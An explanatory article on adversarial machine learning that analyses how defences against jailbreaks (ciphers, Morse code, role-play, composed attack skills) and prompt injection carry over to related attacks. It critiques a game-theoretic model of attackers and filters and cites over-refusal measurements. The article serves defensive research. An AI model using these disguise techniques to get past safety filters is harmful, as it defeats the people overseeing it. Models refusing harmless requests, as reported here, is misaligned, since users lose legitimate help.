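# How far a defence against one attack protects against related attacks in adversarial machine learning

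## Attacks, defences and what it means for protection to carry over

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Most defences start from attacks already seen. For example, suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a filter, a separate program that checks every request before the chatbot answers. Some users get harmful requests past the filter by writing them in a simple cipher, so the company retrains it on examples of these requests mixed with harmless ones. If a harmful request then arrives in Morse code, the filter may or may not stop it, because the retraining covered the cipher but not Morse code.

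Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, built almost exactly this situation into a benchmark for language-model defences. In "Cipher", one of its six attack strategies, the defence gets examples in a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the harder of two tests uses Morse code. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) separates two ways a filter can fail such a test. The filter may be unable to decode the request, or it may decode the request and still return a verdict of "safe". Practice on one cipher has no obvious benefit for decoding another. Such practice might well help with the second failure, because acting on a harmful request after decoding it has little to do with the code used.

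### Attacks

An image classifier is a program that labels pictures. The classic attack makes a small change to the picture so that the classifier gets the label wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the altered picture an adversarial example. A person still sees the original object, often without noticing any change, while the classifier returns a label that the attacker may have chosen in advance. In one well-known case, researchers got a classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

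The attacker finds the change by solving an optimisation problem, searching the pictures x′ that are close enough to the original x for one that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Each definition of "close enough" gives a different type of attack. A common one, ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, allows no single pixel value to change by more than ε. Another limits the total change over the whole picture, and a third lets pixels shift position, as if the picture were printed on rubber. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compare five such definitions in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* and ask when robustness under one carries over to the others.

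Developers usually train language models, which take in and produce text, to decline certain requests. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around those restrictions. Each technique for doing so, such as role-play or encoding the text, is an attack skill. Vassilev and colleagues sort the handmade techniques into two groups. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request into a form that the model can process but that its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher. Attackers can also generate jailbreaks automatically, using a search program or a second language model that keeps rewriting the prompt.

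In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party. Language models increasingly process outside material, such as web pages, emails and files, and they receive it through the same channel as their instructions. Someone who controls a document can therefore plant an instruction in it, which a model may carry out when it processes the document for its user. The user often suffers the harm.

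### Defences

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them correctly. In the version that Kang and colleagues use, the training program takes one small batch of pictures at a time, picks a wrong target label for each picture, runs the attack against the current model, and updates the model on the attacked pictures. This is slow and usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary pictures. Nobody can run every attack during training, so the developer has to choose which attack to use, and the model's protection against the others depends on how far the defence carries over.

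Refusal training is the usual first defence of a language model. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward refusals late in training, until the model declines such requests on its own. They can also include jailbroken versions of these requests, which makes refusal training a form of adversarial training.

A filter leaves the model unchanged and adds a classifier to check its input, its output, or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built by the AI company Anthropic. The team wrote plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block, and a language model generated example requests and replies from those rules. The team then added variants of the examples, made by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, and trained the classifiers on the result together with a large pool of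 harmless text. One classifier scores the request. The other rescores the reply after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts the reply off once the score passes a threshold. Newer filters, such as the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), judge the reply together with the request.

Developers use much the same tools against planted instructions. They train models to rank instructions by how trustworthy their source is, and run detectors over incoming documents.

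### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim. To measure it for jailbreaks, researchers apply the attack to each of a list of harmful requests, send the modified requests to the model and have a judge decide which replies count as successes. The judge can be a person, a text-matching rule or another language model.

Two attacks' success rates are comparable only if the researchers counted successes in the same way, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that they often did not. In one published comparison, a new attack had a success rate of 0.89 and an older one 0.31. For the new attack, the experimenters drew 392 replies to each request and judged the most promising of them, while for the older attack they drew only one reply. A request that succeeds on 1% of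 single tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so much of the difference between the two rates may come from the different counting methods.

A model that refuses everything also has an attack success rate of zero, so evaluating a defence requires measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent four small open models harmful requests and harmless ones on matching themes, first in plain text and then with the letters replaced by look-alike characters, inside a template that announced the encoding. In the disguised form, Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of both the harmful and the harmless requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful ones and 30% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the two refusal rates the harm gap. It was 0.61 for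 Qwen and exactly zero for Llama, although both models had a gap of about 0.8 in plain text. One can argue that refusing all disguised text is sensible, since few honest users write that way. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this, but object to a score that does not distinguish the two models.

Refusals of harmless requests matter when judging whether protection carries over. A filter trained on one cipher may learn to block anything that looks like code. It would then block Morse code too, and its protection would seem to carry over perfectly. Only harmless requests in code would reveal the fault. Peng and colleagues do measure refusals of harmless requests, but they take these requests from WildChat, a collection of real questions to ChatGPT. Few people ask ChatGPT questions in Morse code, so this check would probably miss the fault.

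The first prototype of Sharma and colleagues put robustness ahead of everything else and refused substantially more than their later versions did. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers measure such properties together and plot them against each other. The plot shows when a defence improves one property but worsens another, and whether that is an improvement overall depends on which property matters more.

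### Three distances

Protection may have to carry over a short way or a long way. It helps to separate three distances:

- **New instances of the same attack.** The filter has trained on requests in a Caesar cipher and now receives other requests in a Caesar cipher.
- **A variant within the family.** An attack family is a group of attacks that work in a similar way, for example all attacks that encode the request. Morse code is a variant of this kind.
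- **Another family.** The harmful request arrives in plain English, wrapped in role-play.

With images, protection carries over the shortest distance when it holds for a new picture under the same definition of "close enough" and the same ε. An attack with a larger ε is a variant, and one with a different definition of "close enough" belongs to another family.

Studies use different terms for these distances. Peng and colleagues test "in-distribution" attacks, which are new instances with harmful requests that were not in the training examples, and "out-of-distribution" attacks, which are only variants. Elsewhere, "out-of-distribution" often means a family that the defence was not trained on. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports separate tests on unseen encodings and unseen cipher families, but both would probably fall within Peng and colleagues'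 single Cipher strategy. Vassilev and colleagues put Morse code under "character transformation" and base64, another common code, under "special encoding". Because there is no agreed classification of attacks, it is safer to judge a test by what the study left out of training than by what the study calls it.

All three distances also assume a fixed list of attacks, but in an adaptive attack the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence and can choose whichever distance works.

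The word "transfer" has a second use in this field. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops an attack on one model, often a substitute they have trained or downloaded, and uses it on another. This works surprisingly often, and one explanation is that different models learn partly overlapping boundaries between their categories. Transfer of protection differs in that the defended model stays the same while the attack changes. Even if an attack works on a dozen models, a defence built on that attack may be useless against its nearest variant.

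### Coverage and the transfer ratio

Coverage is the protection that a defence gives against an attack. In an experiment it is the proportional fall in the attack success rate:

coverage = 1 − (success rate after the defence ÷ success rate before it)

The transfer ratio compares two coverages:

transfer ratio = coverage of an attack left out of building the defence ÷ coverage of the attack it was built on

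Suppose a developer trains a filter on attack A, and the success rate of A falls from 80% to 8%. Coverage of A is then 1 − 8/80 = 0.90. The success rate of attack B, which was not used in training, falls from 60% to 30%, so coverage of B is 1 − 30/60 = 0.50. The transfer ratio is 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56, which means that a little over half of the protection has carried over.

The ratio is not a standard measure. This text uses it to compare studies that report their results in different forms. A ratio of 1 means that the defence protects equally well against both attacks, 0 means that no protection carried over, and a negative ratio means that the defence made attack B easier. Coverage is undefined when an attack never worked even without the defence, and Peng and colleagues leave such cases out. The ratio should always be reported with the coverages, because a defence with coverages of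 0.10 and 0.09 has a high ratio but is nearly worthless.

The coverage ratio can depend strongly on the number of tries. Suppose the attacker in the example may try ten times on each request, that the tries are independent and that all requests are equally easy. Without the defence, both attacks then succeed on almost every request. With it, attack A succeeds on 1 − 0.92¹⁰ of the requests, about 57%, and attack B on 1 − 0.70¹⁰, about 97%. Coverage of A drops to 0.43 and coverage of B to 0.03, so the ratio falls from 0.56 to 0.06 even though the filter is the same. Real requests vary in difficulty, which softens the effect, but a ratio from single tries and a ratio from many tries are still different quantities.

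The judge's errors also distort the ratio. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, if the true success rate is α, the measured rate is on average TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge labels correctly and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. If TPR is 0.9, FPR is 0.1, and a perfect defence reduces the true success rates of two attacks from 80% and 20% to zero, the measured rates fall from 74% to 10% and from 26% to 10%. Coverage is then 0.86 for the first attack and 0.62 for the second, a ratio of 0.71, even though all of the protection carried over. The distortion is greatest for weak attacks, so a low ratio on an attack that rarely succeeded before the defence deserves some suspicion.

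Theoretical work uses coverage in a slightly different sense. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model it as the probability that the defence stops an attack, and use a transfer matrix to represent how much effort against one attack skill helps against another. This probability matches the measured fall in success rate if the defence stops the same share of the attempts that would have worked as of those that would have failed anyway. For example, a filter that stops 90% of all attempts at random reduces a success rate of 80% to 8%. The two measures differ if the filter mainly catches attempts that the model would have refused anyway. Such a filter can stop half of all attempts without changing the success rate.

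## The 2026 game of composed attack skills and its transfer assumption

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* models a game between an attacker, who disguises harmful requests, and a defender, who has limited means of stopping them. Wu and colleagues released the paper as a preprint in May 2026, and the International Conference on Machine Learning later accepted it under this title. In the model, protection carries over from one attack to another only through the transfer matrix, whose effect depends on the game's other rules.

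### The moves of the game

An intent is what the attacker wants from the chatbot, for example a guide to cheating in online exams. The game has a fixed list of intents, and p(i) is the probability that an attack pursues intent i. The attacker has a list of skills. Some are well-known jailbreak techniques, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and others are ordinary ways of writing, such as metaphor or technical jargon. A skill composition is a set of k skills used together in one attempt. If the attacker asks for the cheating guide in a poem built on a metaphor, the skills are poetry and metaphor, so k is 2.

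With N skills to choose from, the number of compositions is

n = N! / (k! (N − k)!)

Ten skills give 10 single-skill compositions, 45 pairs and 120 triples. Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) used the same arithmetic in *Skill-Mix* to test chatbots. They asked chatbots for a few sentences on a given topic that showed k randomly chosen skills at once, and pointed out that 1,000 skills yield more than ten billion sets of four. Hardly any of these sets can have appeared in the training data, so a chatbot that copes with them is combining skills in new ways. A defender likewise cannot have prepared for every combination of attack skills.

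The attacker draws an intent, picks a composition and writes a prompt that combines the two. The language model answers, and a filter checks the prompt and the answer together. The attacker scores 1 if the filter lets the answer through and 0 otherwise. "Filter" here means any kind of defence, including the model's own refusal training. The scoring is crude because a barely useful answer counts as much as a complete one. The game includes no harmless requests, so it does not directly penalise over-refusal.

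The defender assigns an amount of effort r(i,s) to each pair of intent i and composition s. No amount can be negative, and the total over all pairs cannot exceed a budget c. Wu and colleagues also assume that c is no larger than n. The budget stands for anything that limits a real defence, including training data, computing time, electricity, and the loss of usefulness that comes with stricter safety training. One unit of effort therefore does not correspond to any particular number of dollars or training examples.

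The defender moves first. For each intent, a "best-response attacker" then uses the composition with the lowest coverage. This is an idealised adaptive attack, since a real attacker can only estimate coverage by trying things out. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker who always uses the same skill, or who searches for a good composition by trial and error, cannot do better. Any rule for choosing compositions gives the attacker an average of their coverages, and an average is never lower than its smallest value. A defence that holds against the best-response attacker therefore holds at least as well against the others, as long as they choose from the same list.

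### How effort turns into coverage

The defender's effort produces coverage according to the formula

a(i,s) = min{1, Σₜ T(t→s) · r(i,t)}

Here a(i,s) is the coverage of composition s when the attacker uses it for intent i, and r(i,t) is the effort spent on composition t for the same intent. The transfer matrix entry T(t→s) is the coverage of s that one unit of effort on t yields. The sum runs over all compositions t, including s itself. The minimum caps the result at 1, because coverage in the model is a probability.

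Suppose an attacker with one intent can use any of three single skills: a Caesar cipher, Morse code or role-play. Suppose also that one unit of defensive effort on the cipher yields 0.9 coverage of the cipher, 0.4 of Morse code and none of role-play, so half a unit yields 0.45, 0.20 and 0. If a unit on Morse code yields 0.9 coverage of Morse code, 0.4 of the cipher and none of role-play, adding half a unit there brings both codes to 0.65. Role-play coverage is still 0, so the attacker uses role-play.

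If the defender spends everything on t, and no coverage has reached 1, the transfer ratio from t to s is the ratio of two matrix entries, T(t→s)/T(t→t), which is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, in the example. If the defender spends two units on the cipher, coverage of the cipher stops at 1 while coverage of Morse code rises to 0.8, so the ratio becomes 0.8 even though the matrix has not changed. A high ratio in an experiment may therefore mean that the two attacks are closely related, or only that the defence could not improve any further against the attack it was built on.

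The formula adds up coverage from different sources, so two defences that each stop half of all attempts would together stop everything. If they worked independently, they would stop only three quarters. The formula also confines protection to a single intent. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues treat each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, as a separate intent. The formula therefore implies that training a filter on one of these requests in a cipher does nothing against another in the same cipher. Protection against new instances of the same attack is usually the easiest kind to achieve. The game leaves it out whenever the harmful request changes, which makes the defender's position look worse than it probably is.

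### The equilibrium without transfer

For any transfer matrix, the attacker's success rate when both sides play as well as they can is

J = 1 − max Σᵢ p(i) · minₛ a(i,s)

The minimum is the attacker's choice of the least covered composition, and the maximum is the defender's choice of how to spend the budget. Wu and colleagues solve this in closed form only for T = I, the identity matrix, which has 1 in every diagonal entry and 0 everywhere else. Each unit of effort then yields one unit of coverage of its own composition and nothing carries over. The result is

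J = 1 − (c/n) · max p(i)

To see why, suppose the defender sets aside b units for one intent. The attacker will pick the least covered composition, so any extra effort on the others is wasted. The defender therefore does best by putting b/n units on each composition. A unit put on intent i then stops a share p(i)/n of all attacks. This share is largest for the most probable intent, so the defender does best by putting all the units there.

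The attacker can guarantee the same success rate without knowing anything about the defence. If they pick compositions uniformly at random, the average coverage they meet for an intent is b/n, however the defender has spread the effort. Probing for weak points therefore helps only when the defender has departed from perfect play by covering some compositions better than others, as every defender does in practice.

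In an example with ten skills, a budget of c = 10 and six equally likely intents, max p(i) is 1/6. With single skills, n is 10 and J = 1 − (10/10)/6 = 0.833. The defender can either cover all ten skills completely for one intent and leave the other five open, or cover every intent-skill pair at one sixth, with the same result. With pairs of skills, n is 45 and J = 1 − (10/45)/6 = 0.963.

| Skills per attempt (k) | Compositions (n) | Attack success (J) |
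|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.833 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.963 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.986 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.993 |

The defender would need 45 units instead of ten to bring attack success with pairs back down to 0.833. With ten skills, however, the number of compositions peaks at k = 5 and falls back to ten at k = 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defence fails completely as skill mixtures become more numerous and complex, but this holds only if the list of skills also grows.

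Long compositions also have a drawback for the attacker, because an answer wrapped in several disguises is harder to use. An appendix to the paper models this by multiplying the attacker's score by a factor g(k) that shrinks towards zero as k grows. Suppose each skill removes a tenth of the answer's remaining usefulness. The attacker's score in the example is then 0.9 × 0.833 = 0.75 for single skills, 0.81 × 0.963 = 0.78 for pairs and 0.729 × 0.986 = 0.72 for triples, so pairs are best. Wu and colleagues prove that some finite k is always best, and they advise defenders to concentrate on moderately complex attacks.

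When the intents are not equally likely, the formula implies that the defender should put the whole budget into the most probable intent, even if it is only slightly more probable than the next, and leave the rest unprotected. No company would do this, but it is optimal in the game because the score counts only the expected number of successful attacks. *Concealment of Intent* (Wu, Umrawal and Varshney, 2025) presented an earlier version of the game in which the defender divides the budget in proportion to the probabilities, so the equilibrium has Σ p(i)² in place of max p(i). The two formulas agree when the intents are equally likely. For three intents with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and c = n, the older formula gives an attack success of 0.62 and the newer one 0.50. The newer one is right, because the defender always gains by moving effort from a less probable intent to a more probable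 one.

The defender's disadvantage depends heavily on the assumption that T = I, which means that effort against one pair of skills, such as metaphor plus poem, does nothing against an overlapping pair, such as metaphor plus haiku. Each of the 45 pairs in the example shares a skill with 16 others. Suppose that a unit of effort on one pair also gave each of those 16 a coverage of 0.25. Every pair would then have an incoming transfer of 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5, and the same ten units would stop five times as many attacks. Attack success would fall from 0.963 to 0.815, which is lower than the 0.833 for single skills without transfer. A fairly modest amount of transfer between overlapping pairs would therefore cancel the attacker's gain from using pairs.

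Wu and colleagues put more weight on another solution, deception. The defender answers some harmful requests with harmless, useless text, so that a well-covered composition looks like a weak point. If the deception works, the defender has to cover only one composition per intent, and the formula no longer includes n. Six units would then stop every attack in the example. In a test on four language models, the attack's score fell by between 40% and 71%. The experimenters had forced the attacker to use the combinations that the models resisted best, so these figures measure the effect of a successful deception, not whether a real attacker would be deceived.

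### The transfer assumption

The main part of the paper allows any matrix without negative entries. The restriction on it appears in the same appendix as the factor g(k), which extends the base game to make it more realistic. Assumption B.2, "Imperfect and bounded skill transfer", requires that for every composition s

T(s→s) ≥ α > 0  and  Σₜ T(t→s) ≤ L < ∞

The inequality with α requires self-coverage: one unit of effort on a composition must yield at least α coverage of that same composition, where α is positive and the same for all compositions. The inequality with L limits incoming transfer. If the defender put one unit of effort into every composition, including s, and coverage were not capped at 1, the contributions to the coverage of s would total at most L. The identity matrix satisfies both conditions with α = L = 1, and the example with overlapping pairs satisfies them with α =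 1 and L = 5.

Wu and colleagues call the equilibrium without transfer conservative, meaning that it does not overstate the defence. This is true if a unit of effort always yields at least one unit of coverage of its own composition, because positive entries elsewhere in the matrix can then only help the defender. But α may be smaller than 1. If every diagonal entry were 0.5 and nothing transferred between compositions, attack success with single skills in the worked case would be 0.917, higher than the 0.833 at the supposedly conservative equilibrium.

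Wu and colleagues argue for the assumption from practical experience, in which better detection of one attack pattern often gives partial and limited protection against similar patterns. A realistic game should therefore include some transfer, which the identity matrix leaves out.

Self-coverage rules out wholly misdirected effort, such as a company training its filter on requests in a cipher and becoming no better at stopping requests in that cipher. This can happen when training goes wrong, but the company would then need to fix its training before it made sense to ask how to divide its budget. The condition is also very weak, since any positive α satisfies it.

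The limit on incoming transfer is meant to exclude the opposite extreme, in which a defender could "defend once, cover everything". It restricts only what each composition receives, however, and leaves open how much one can pass on to others. Wu and colleagues consider that extreme unrealistic, and experience supports them. Developers have trained models against known jailbreaks for years, and new ones keep working. To support the limited budget, the paper cites a 2025 study by Bisconti and colleagues of harmful requests written as poems. The study fits limited transfer just as well, since jailbreaks could survive because the budget is small or because transfer is weak.

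The assumption also has the advantage of not requiring anyone to know which skills are related. Any result that follows from the two conditions holds for every matrix that satisfies them, so a theorist can prove such results before anyone has measured an entry. Wu and colleagues use the assumption this way to argue that a growing budget brings diminishing returns.

They cite no study for the claim about partial protection. Their 2026 matrix also allows only for helpful effects between attacks, because its entries cannot be negative. *Concealment of Intent* had no transfer matrix, but in its list of limitations Wu, Umrawal and Varshney noted that combinations of intent and skill may affect each other in both directions, so getting better at stopping one may make a defence better or worse at stopping another. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which includes a measured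 table of transfer between threats, reports a harmful effect. Training the open model Gemma-3-27B on a threat labelled "frustration" raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 0.49 to 0.87, a coverage of about −0.78.

### What the simulations and experiments tested

Wu and colleagues checked their equilibrium with simulations that all used T = I. The main one had six intents, 30 skills and a budget of 10, which the defender first divided at random. At each of 12,000 steps, the program found the least covered skills for each intent, shifted effort towards them, giving more weight to likelier intents, and brought the total back to 10. Attack success fell steadily and approached the predicted value. By the end, nearly all the effort was on the most probable intent, spread almost evenly over the 30 skills. Further runs with 10 to 80 skills also followed the formula.

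These simulations confirm the algebra. They also show that a defender could reach the equilibrium through many small corrections, without calculating it in advance, if they could see the coverage of every skill. The simulations cannot provide evidence about transfer, because the program set the off-diagonal entries to zero.

No one has estimated the matrix for this game, and the paper gives no values for α or L. An estimate would require building a defence against each composition and measuring its coverage of every composition. Ten single skills would require ten defences and 100 measurements, while their 45 pairs would require 45 defences and 2,025 measurements. The results would hold only for one model and one way of training it. Researchers could reduce the work by measuring only single skills and assuming a rule for how they combine, but they would then have to test that rule.

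In an experiment on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the share of replies that passed the filter and helped the attacker rose from 0.20 with two available skills to 0.31 with five and 0.45 with ten, and it reached 0.50 with pairs of skills. This shows that a wider choice of skills helps an attacker who can look for weak points. The experimenters did not train a defence on some skills and test it on others, so the results do not show how much protection carries over between skills.

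In *Player One*, a University of Illinois news article, Smith (2026) quotes Wu on the next steps for making the framework more realistic. Wu would first study how the defence generalises across related skills. He also wants to study false positives, meaning over-refusal.

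## What self-coverage and a cap on total transfer do and do not guarantee

Wu and colleagues intend Assumption B.2, which sets a minimum α for self-coverage and a limit L on incoming transfer, to rule out a defence that covers everything at once. The short calculations that follow test whether it does. Only the proposition on diminishing returns comes from their paper.

### What one unit of effort can guarantee

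The closed formula in the paper applies only without transfer, but the game has a fairly simple solution for any matrix. Take a single intent and ignore for a moment the rule that coverage stops at 1. The attacker will use the least covered composition, so the defender wants to raise the lowest coverage as far as possible. Let g be the highest value that one unit of effort can achieve:

g = max minₛ Σₜ T(t→s) · r(t), where the efforts r(t) add up to 1

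Multiplying every r(t) by b multiplies every sum by b, so without the ceiling, b units raise the lowest coverage to g·b. With the ceiling, the lowest coverage is min{1, g·b}, so covering the intent completely takes 1/g units.

A unit spent on intent i therefore stops a share g·p(i) of all attacks until that intent is completely covered. The defender does best to start with the most probable intent, finish it and then move on to the next. For any budget up to 1/g, the attacker's success rate is

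J = 1 − g · c · max p(i)

Without transfer, g is 1/n, which gives the paper's formula. The attacker's success rate depends on the matrix only through g, regardless of the matrix's size. The two conditions in Assumption B.2 are therefore useful to the extent that they narrow the range of g.

Self-coverage sets a minimum. If the defender spreads one unit evenly over all n compositions, each gets at least α/n from its own share, and the other entries can only add to this because none is negative. So g is at least α/n. If α is at most 1 and c at most n, it follows that

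J ≤ 1 − (α · c/n) · max p(i)

In the earlier example with ten skills, a budget of ten and six equally likely intents, an α of 0.5 keeps the success rate of attacks with pairs at or below 0.981. Self-coverage alone cannot guarantee a lower limit, because a matrix with α on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere reaches this one exactly.

### A limit that every finite matrix meets

The other condition requires that incoming transfer never exceed some finite L. This excludes nothing within any one game, because the list of compositions is finite and the largest incoming transfer among them can serve as L. Even a matrix of all ones, in which effort on any composition covers all of them, meets the condition, with an L of 45 for the 45 pairs.

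It does exclude something if L has to stay the same while the list of compositions grows. A matrix of ones fails this stricter test as soon as n exceeds L. But so does a more plausible kind of transfer. In the earlier example, a unit of effort on one pair of skills also gave a coverage of 0.25 to every pair that shared a skill with it. With N skills, each pair overlaps with 2(N − 2) others, so its incoming transfer is

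1 + 0.25 · 2(N − 2) = N/2

This is 5 for ten skills and 50 for a hundred, and no fixed L can hold.

Such transfer greatly reduces the number of units the defender needs. A hundred skills form 4,950 pairs, and without transfer the defender needs 4,950 units to cover one intent completely, compared with 100 units if the attacker may use only single skills. With a coverage of 0.25 between overlapping pairs, g is (N/2)/n, or 1/(N − 1), for N skills and n pairs, and the defender needs only 99 units. The attacker then gains nothing from using pairs, however many skills there are.

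Whether overlapping combinations keep helping each other as strongly as the list grows is an empirical question. *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, an analysis of 32 papers on attacks published over two years, gives some reason to think that much of this help persists. The researchers extracted the skills used in these attacks and compressed them into a smaller dictionary of basic skills. They could explain unseen attacks as combinations of a few earlier skills, and the explanations improved as the dictionary covered more skills. Training a model on varied combinations of basic skills instead of individual attacks made it substantially more robust to attacks it had not seen. These results do not measure any entry of the matrix, and transfer could still weaken slowly as skills accumulate. But they suggest that a fixed L needs evidence and should not be treated as a harmless technical condition.

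### Incoming and outgoing transfer

Even a fixed L does not rule out "defend once, cover everything". Suppose there is one intent, a budget of one unit and three skills, A, B and C. In each of two possible matrices, a row shows what a unit of effort on one skill yields. In the first matrix, A and B help each other.

| Mutual matrix: effort on | A | B | C | Outgoing transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
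| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Incoming transfer | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | |

In the other, A is a hub, a skill whose defence covers all the rest.

| Hub matrix: effort on | A | B | C | Outgoing transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Incoming transfer | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | |

With the mutual matrix, suppose the defender puts a share x of the effort on A, x on B and the remaining 1 − 2x on C. Coverage is then 1.5x for A and B and 1 − 2x for C. These are equal at x = 2/7, which puts 3/7 of the effort on C and gives every skill a coverage of 3/7, so the attacker succeeds 4/7 of the time, or about 57%. No other split does better, because an attacker who uses A, B and C with probabilities 2/7, 2/7 and 3/7 meets an average coverage of 3/7 however the defender divides the effort, and the lowest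 coverage cannot be higher than the average.

With the hub matrix, the defender puts the whole unit on A. All three skills then have coverage 1, so the attacker never succeeds.

Both matrices satisfy Assumption B.2 with α = 0.5 and L = 1.5. So does a matrix with 0.5 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, under which the attacker succeeds 5/6 of the time. Someone who knows only α and L therefore cannot tell whether attacks in this game never succeed, usually succeed or succeed at some rate in between. Adding skills does not remove this uncertainty, because each new skill can cover itself at 0.5 and receive a coverage of 1 from A, for an incoming transfer of 1.5 again. One unit of effort would then still stop every attack, even with a million skills.

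Outgoing transfer is a row sum, and incoming transfer is a column sum. Both sets of sums add up the same entries, so their averages are equal, and limiting incoming transfer to L also keeps the average outgoing transfer at or below L. In the hub matrix, that average is 4/3. But a defender who can spend everything on the hub has no reason to spend anything on an average skill.

The limit on incoming transfer guarantees that the coverage of a composition cannot exceed L times the largest effort spent on any one composition, so b units never yield a coverage above L·b. Hence g is at most L, and covering an intent completely takes at least 1/L units. This minimum does not depend on n, so the attacker gets no benefit from a longer list. It is also very low, since with L = 5 it is a fifth of a unit, and the defender in the ten-skill example has ten units.

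Hubs may well exist in practice, and a filter that checks answers is one candidate. Role-play, poetry and a cipher disguise a request in different ways, but if the model then answers in plain language, the harmful answers may look much alike. Training the filter on answers obtained through one disguise could then help against all of them. Skills that also disguise the answer would still escape the filter.

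### A limit on outgoing transfer

Suppose instead that no composition has an outgoing transfer above R:

Σₛ T(t→s) ≤ R for every t

One unit of effort, wherever the defender puts it, then adds at most R to the total coverage of an intent, and b units add at most R·b. Spread over n compositions, this is an average coverage of at most R·b/n. An attacker who picks compositions at random meets this average, and one who picks the least covered does at least as well. So g is at most R/n. Together with the guarantee from self-coverage, under the same conditions on α and c, this gives

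1 − (R · c/n) · max p(i) ≤ J ≤ 1 − (α · c/n) · max p(i)

Without transfer, α and R are both 1, the lower and upper limits coincide, and the result is again the formula in the paper. With pairs of skills in the ten-skill example, α = 0.5 and R = 5, attacks succeed between 81.5% and 98.1% of the time. If the list grows to a hundred skills while the budget and R stay the same, the lower limit rises to 99.8%. The defender therefore falls further behind as combinations multiply, even with some transfer, which is the conclusion Wu and colleagues want. A hub that covers every composition has an outgoing transfer of n or more, so any fixed R rules it out once the list is long enough.

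Wu and colleagues needed no such condition in *Concealment of Intent* because they measured the budget in coverage itself. Total coverage could not exceed c, so covering many compositions always required a large budget. In the later model, the budget limits effort instead, and a cap on outgoing transfer restores a limit on total coverage, which is now R·c rather than c.

The ratio R/n matters more than R alone. Between overlapping pairs, outgoing transfer is N/2 and grows without limit, but the number of pairs grows faster, so attack success still approaches 100%, though only as fast as it would with single skills. If effort on each composition helped against a fixed share of all the others, R/n would stay constant, and a longer list would not hurt the defender. According to the lay summary of *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*, attackers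 can create many more combinations than defenders can realistically monitor. Whether that is a problem depends on how many combinations a defender can cover without monitoring them.

Wu and colleagues may have had symmetric transfer in mind, since they justify the assumption by partial protection against "similar patterns", and similarity is symmetric. If T(t→s) always equals T(s→t), each composition's incoming transfer equals its outgoing transfer, so L can serve as R and both bounds hold. For example, the mutual matrix is symmetric, and the lower bound on attack success is 1 − 1.5/3 = 0.5, compared with a true value of 0.57.

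The reply works if the matrix is symmetric, but that is a strong condition, and the paper does not state it. Symmetry can fail even when the same fraction of protection carries over in both directions. Suppose that a unit of effort spent on Morse code gives a coverage of 1 against it, while a unit spent on a Caesar cipher gives only 0.5 because the cipher is harder to defend against. If half of the protection carries over each way, the entry from Morse code to the cipher is 0.5, and the entry from the cipher to Morse code is 0.25. It would be simpler to add the limit on outgoing transfer to the assumption.

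### The proposition on diminishing returns

Wu and colleagues use Assumption B.2 in Proposition B.5, under which each increase in the defence budget reduces the attacker's success by less than the one before. They take this as a theoretical explanation for the safety plateaus in real deployments. They also conclude that defenders should concentrate on high-risk clusters of attacks and on mechanisms that generalise, instead of covering everything evenly.

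The proof treats the defender's choice as an optimisation problem in which coverage cannot exceed 1 or the sum of the contributions to it. These constraints are linear, so the defender can average two plans. For example, averaging the best plan for 10 units with the best plan for 20 gives a plan that uses 15 units and achieves the average of the two results. The best plan for 15 units is at least as good. The best result is therefore a concave function of the budget, which means that an extra unit never achieves more than the unit before it.

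The argument doesn't need bounded transfer. Wu and colleagues use it to show that the best result is finite, but the ceiling of 1 already ensures that. The proof holds for any matrix without negative entries, including the hub matrix. It applies to maximising a fixed weighted sum of all the coverages, whereas the attacker in the game looks only for the lowest one. The proof extends easily to the lowest coverage, because the lowest coverage under a mixed plan is also at least as high as the average of the lowest coverages under the two original plans.

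However, this conclusion only rules out rising returns, so each unit of budget may reduce attack success by exactly as much as the one before. Suppose there are ten single skills, no transfer, and three intents with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each of the first ten units reduces attack success by 5 percentage points, each of the next ten by 3, and each of the last ten by 2, after which no attack succeeds. Returns fall only when the defender finishes one intent and moves on to a less probable one. Wu and colleagues assume that the budget is at most n, which is ten here, so returns are constant over the whole range they consider. If the intents were equally likely, returns would stay constant until no attack could succeed.

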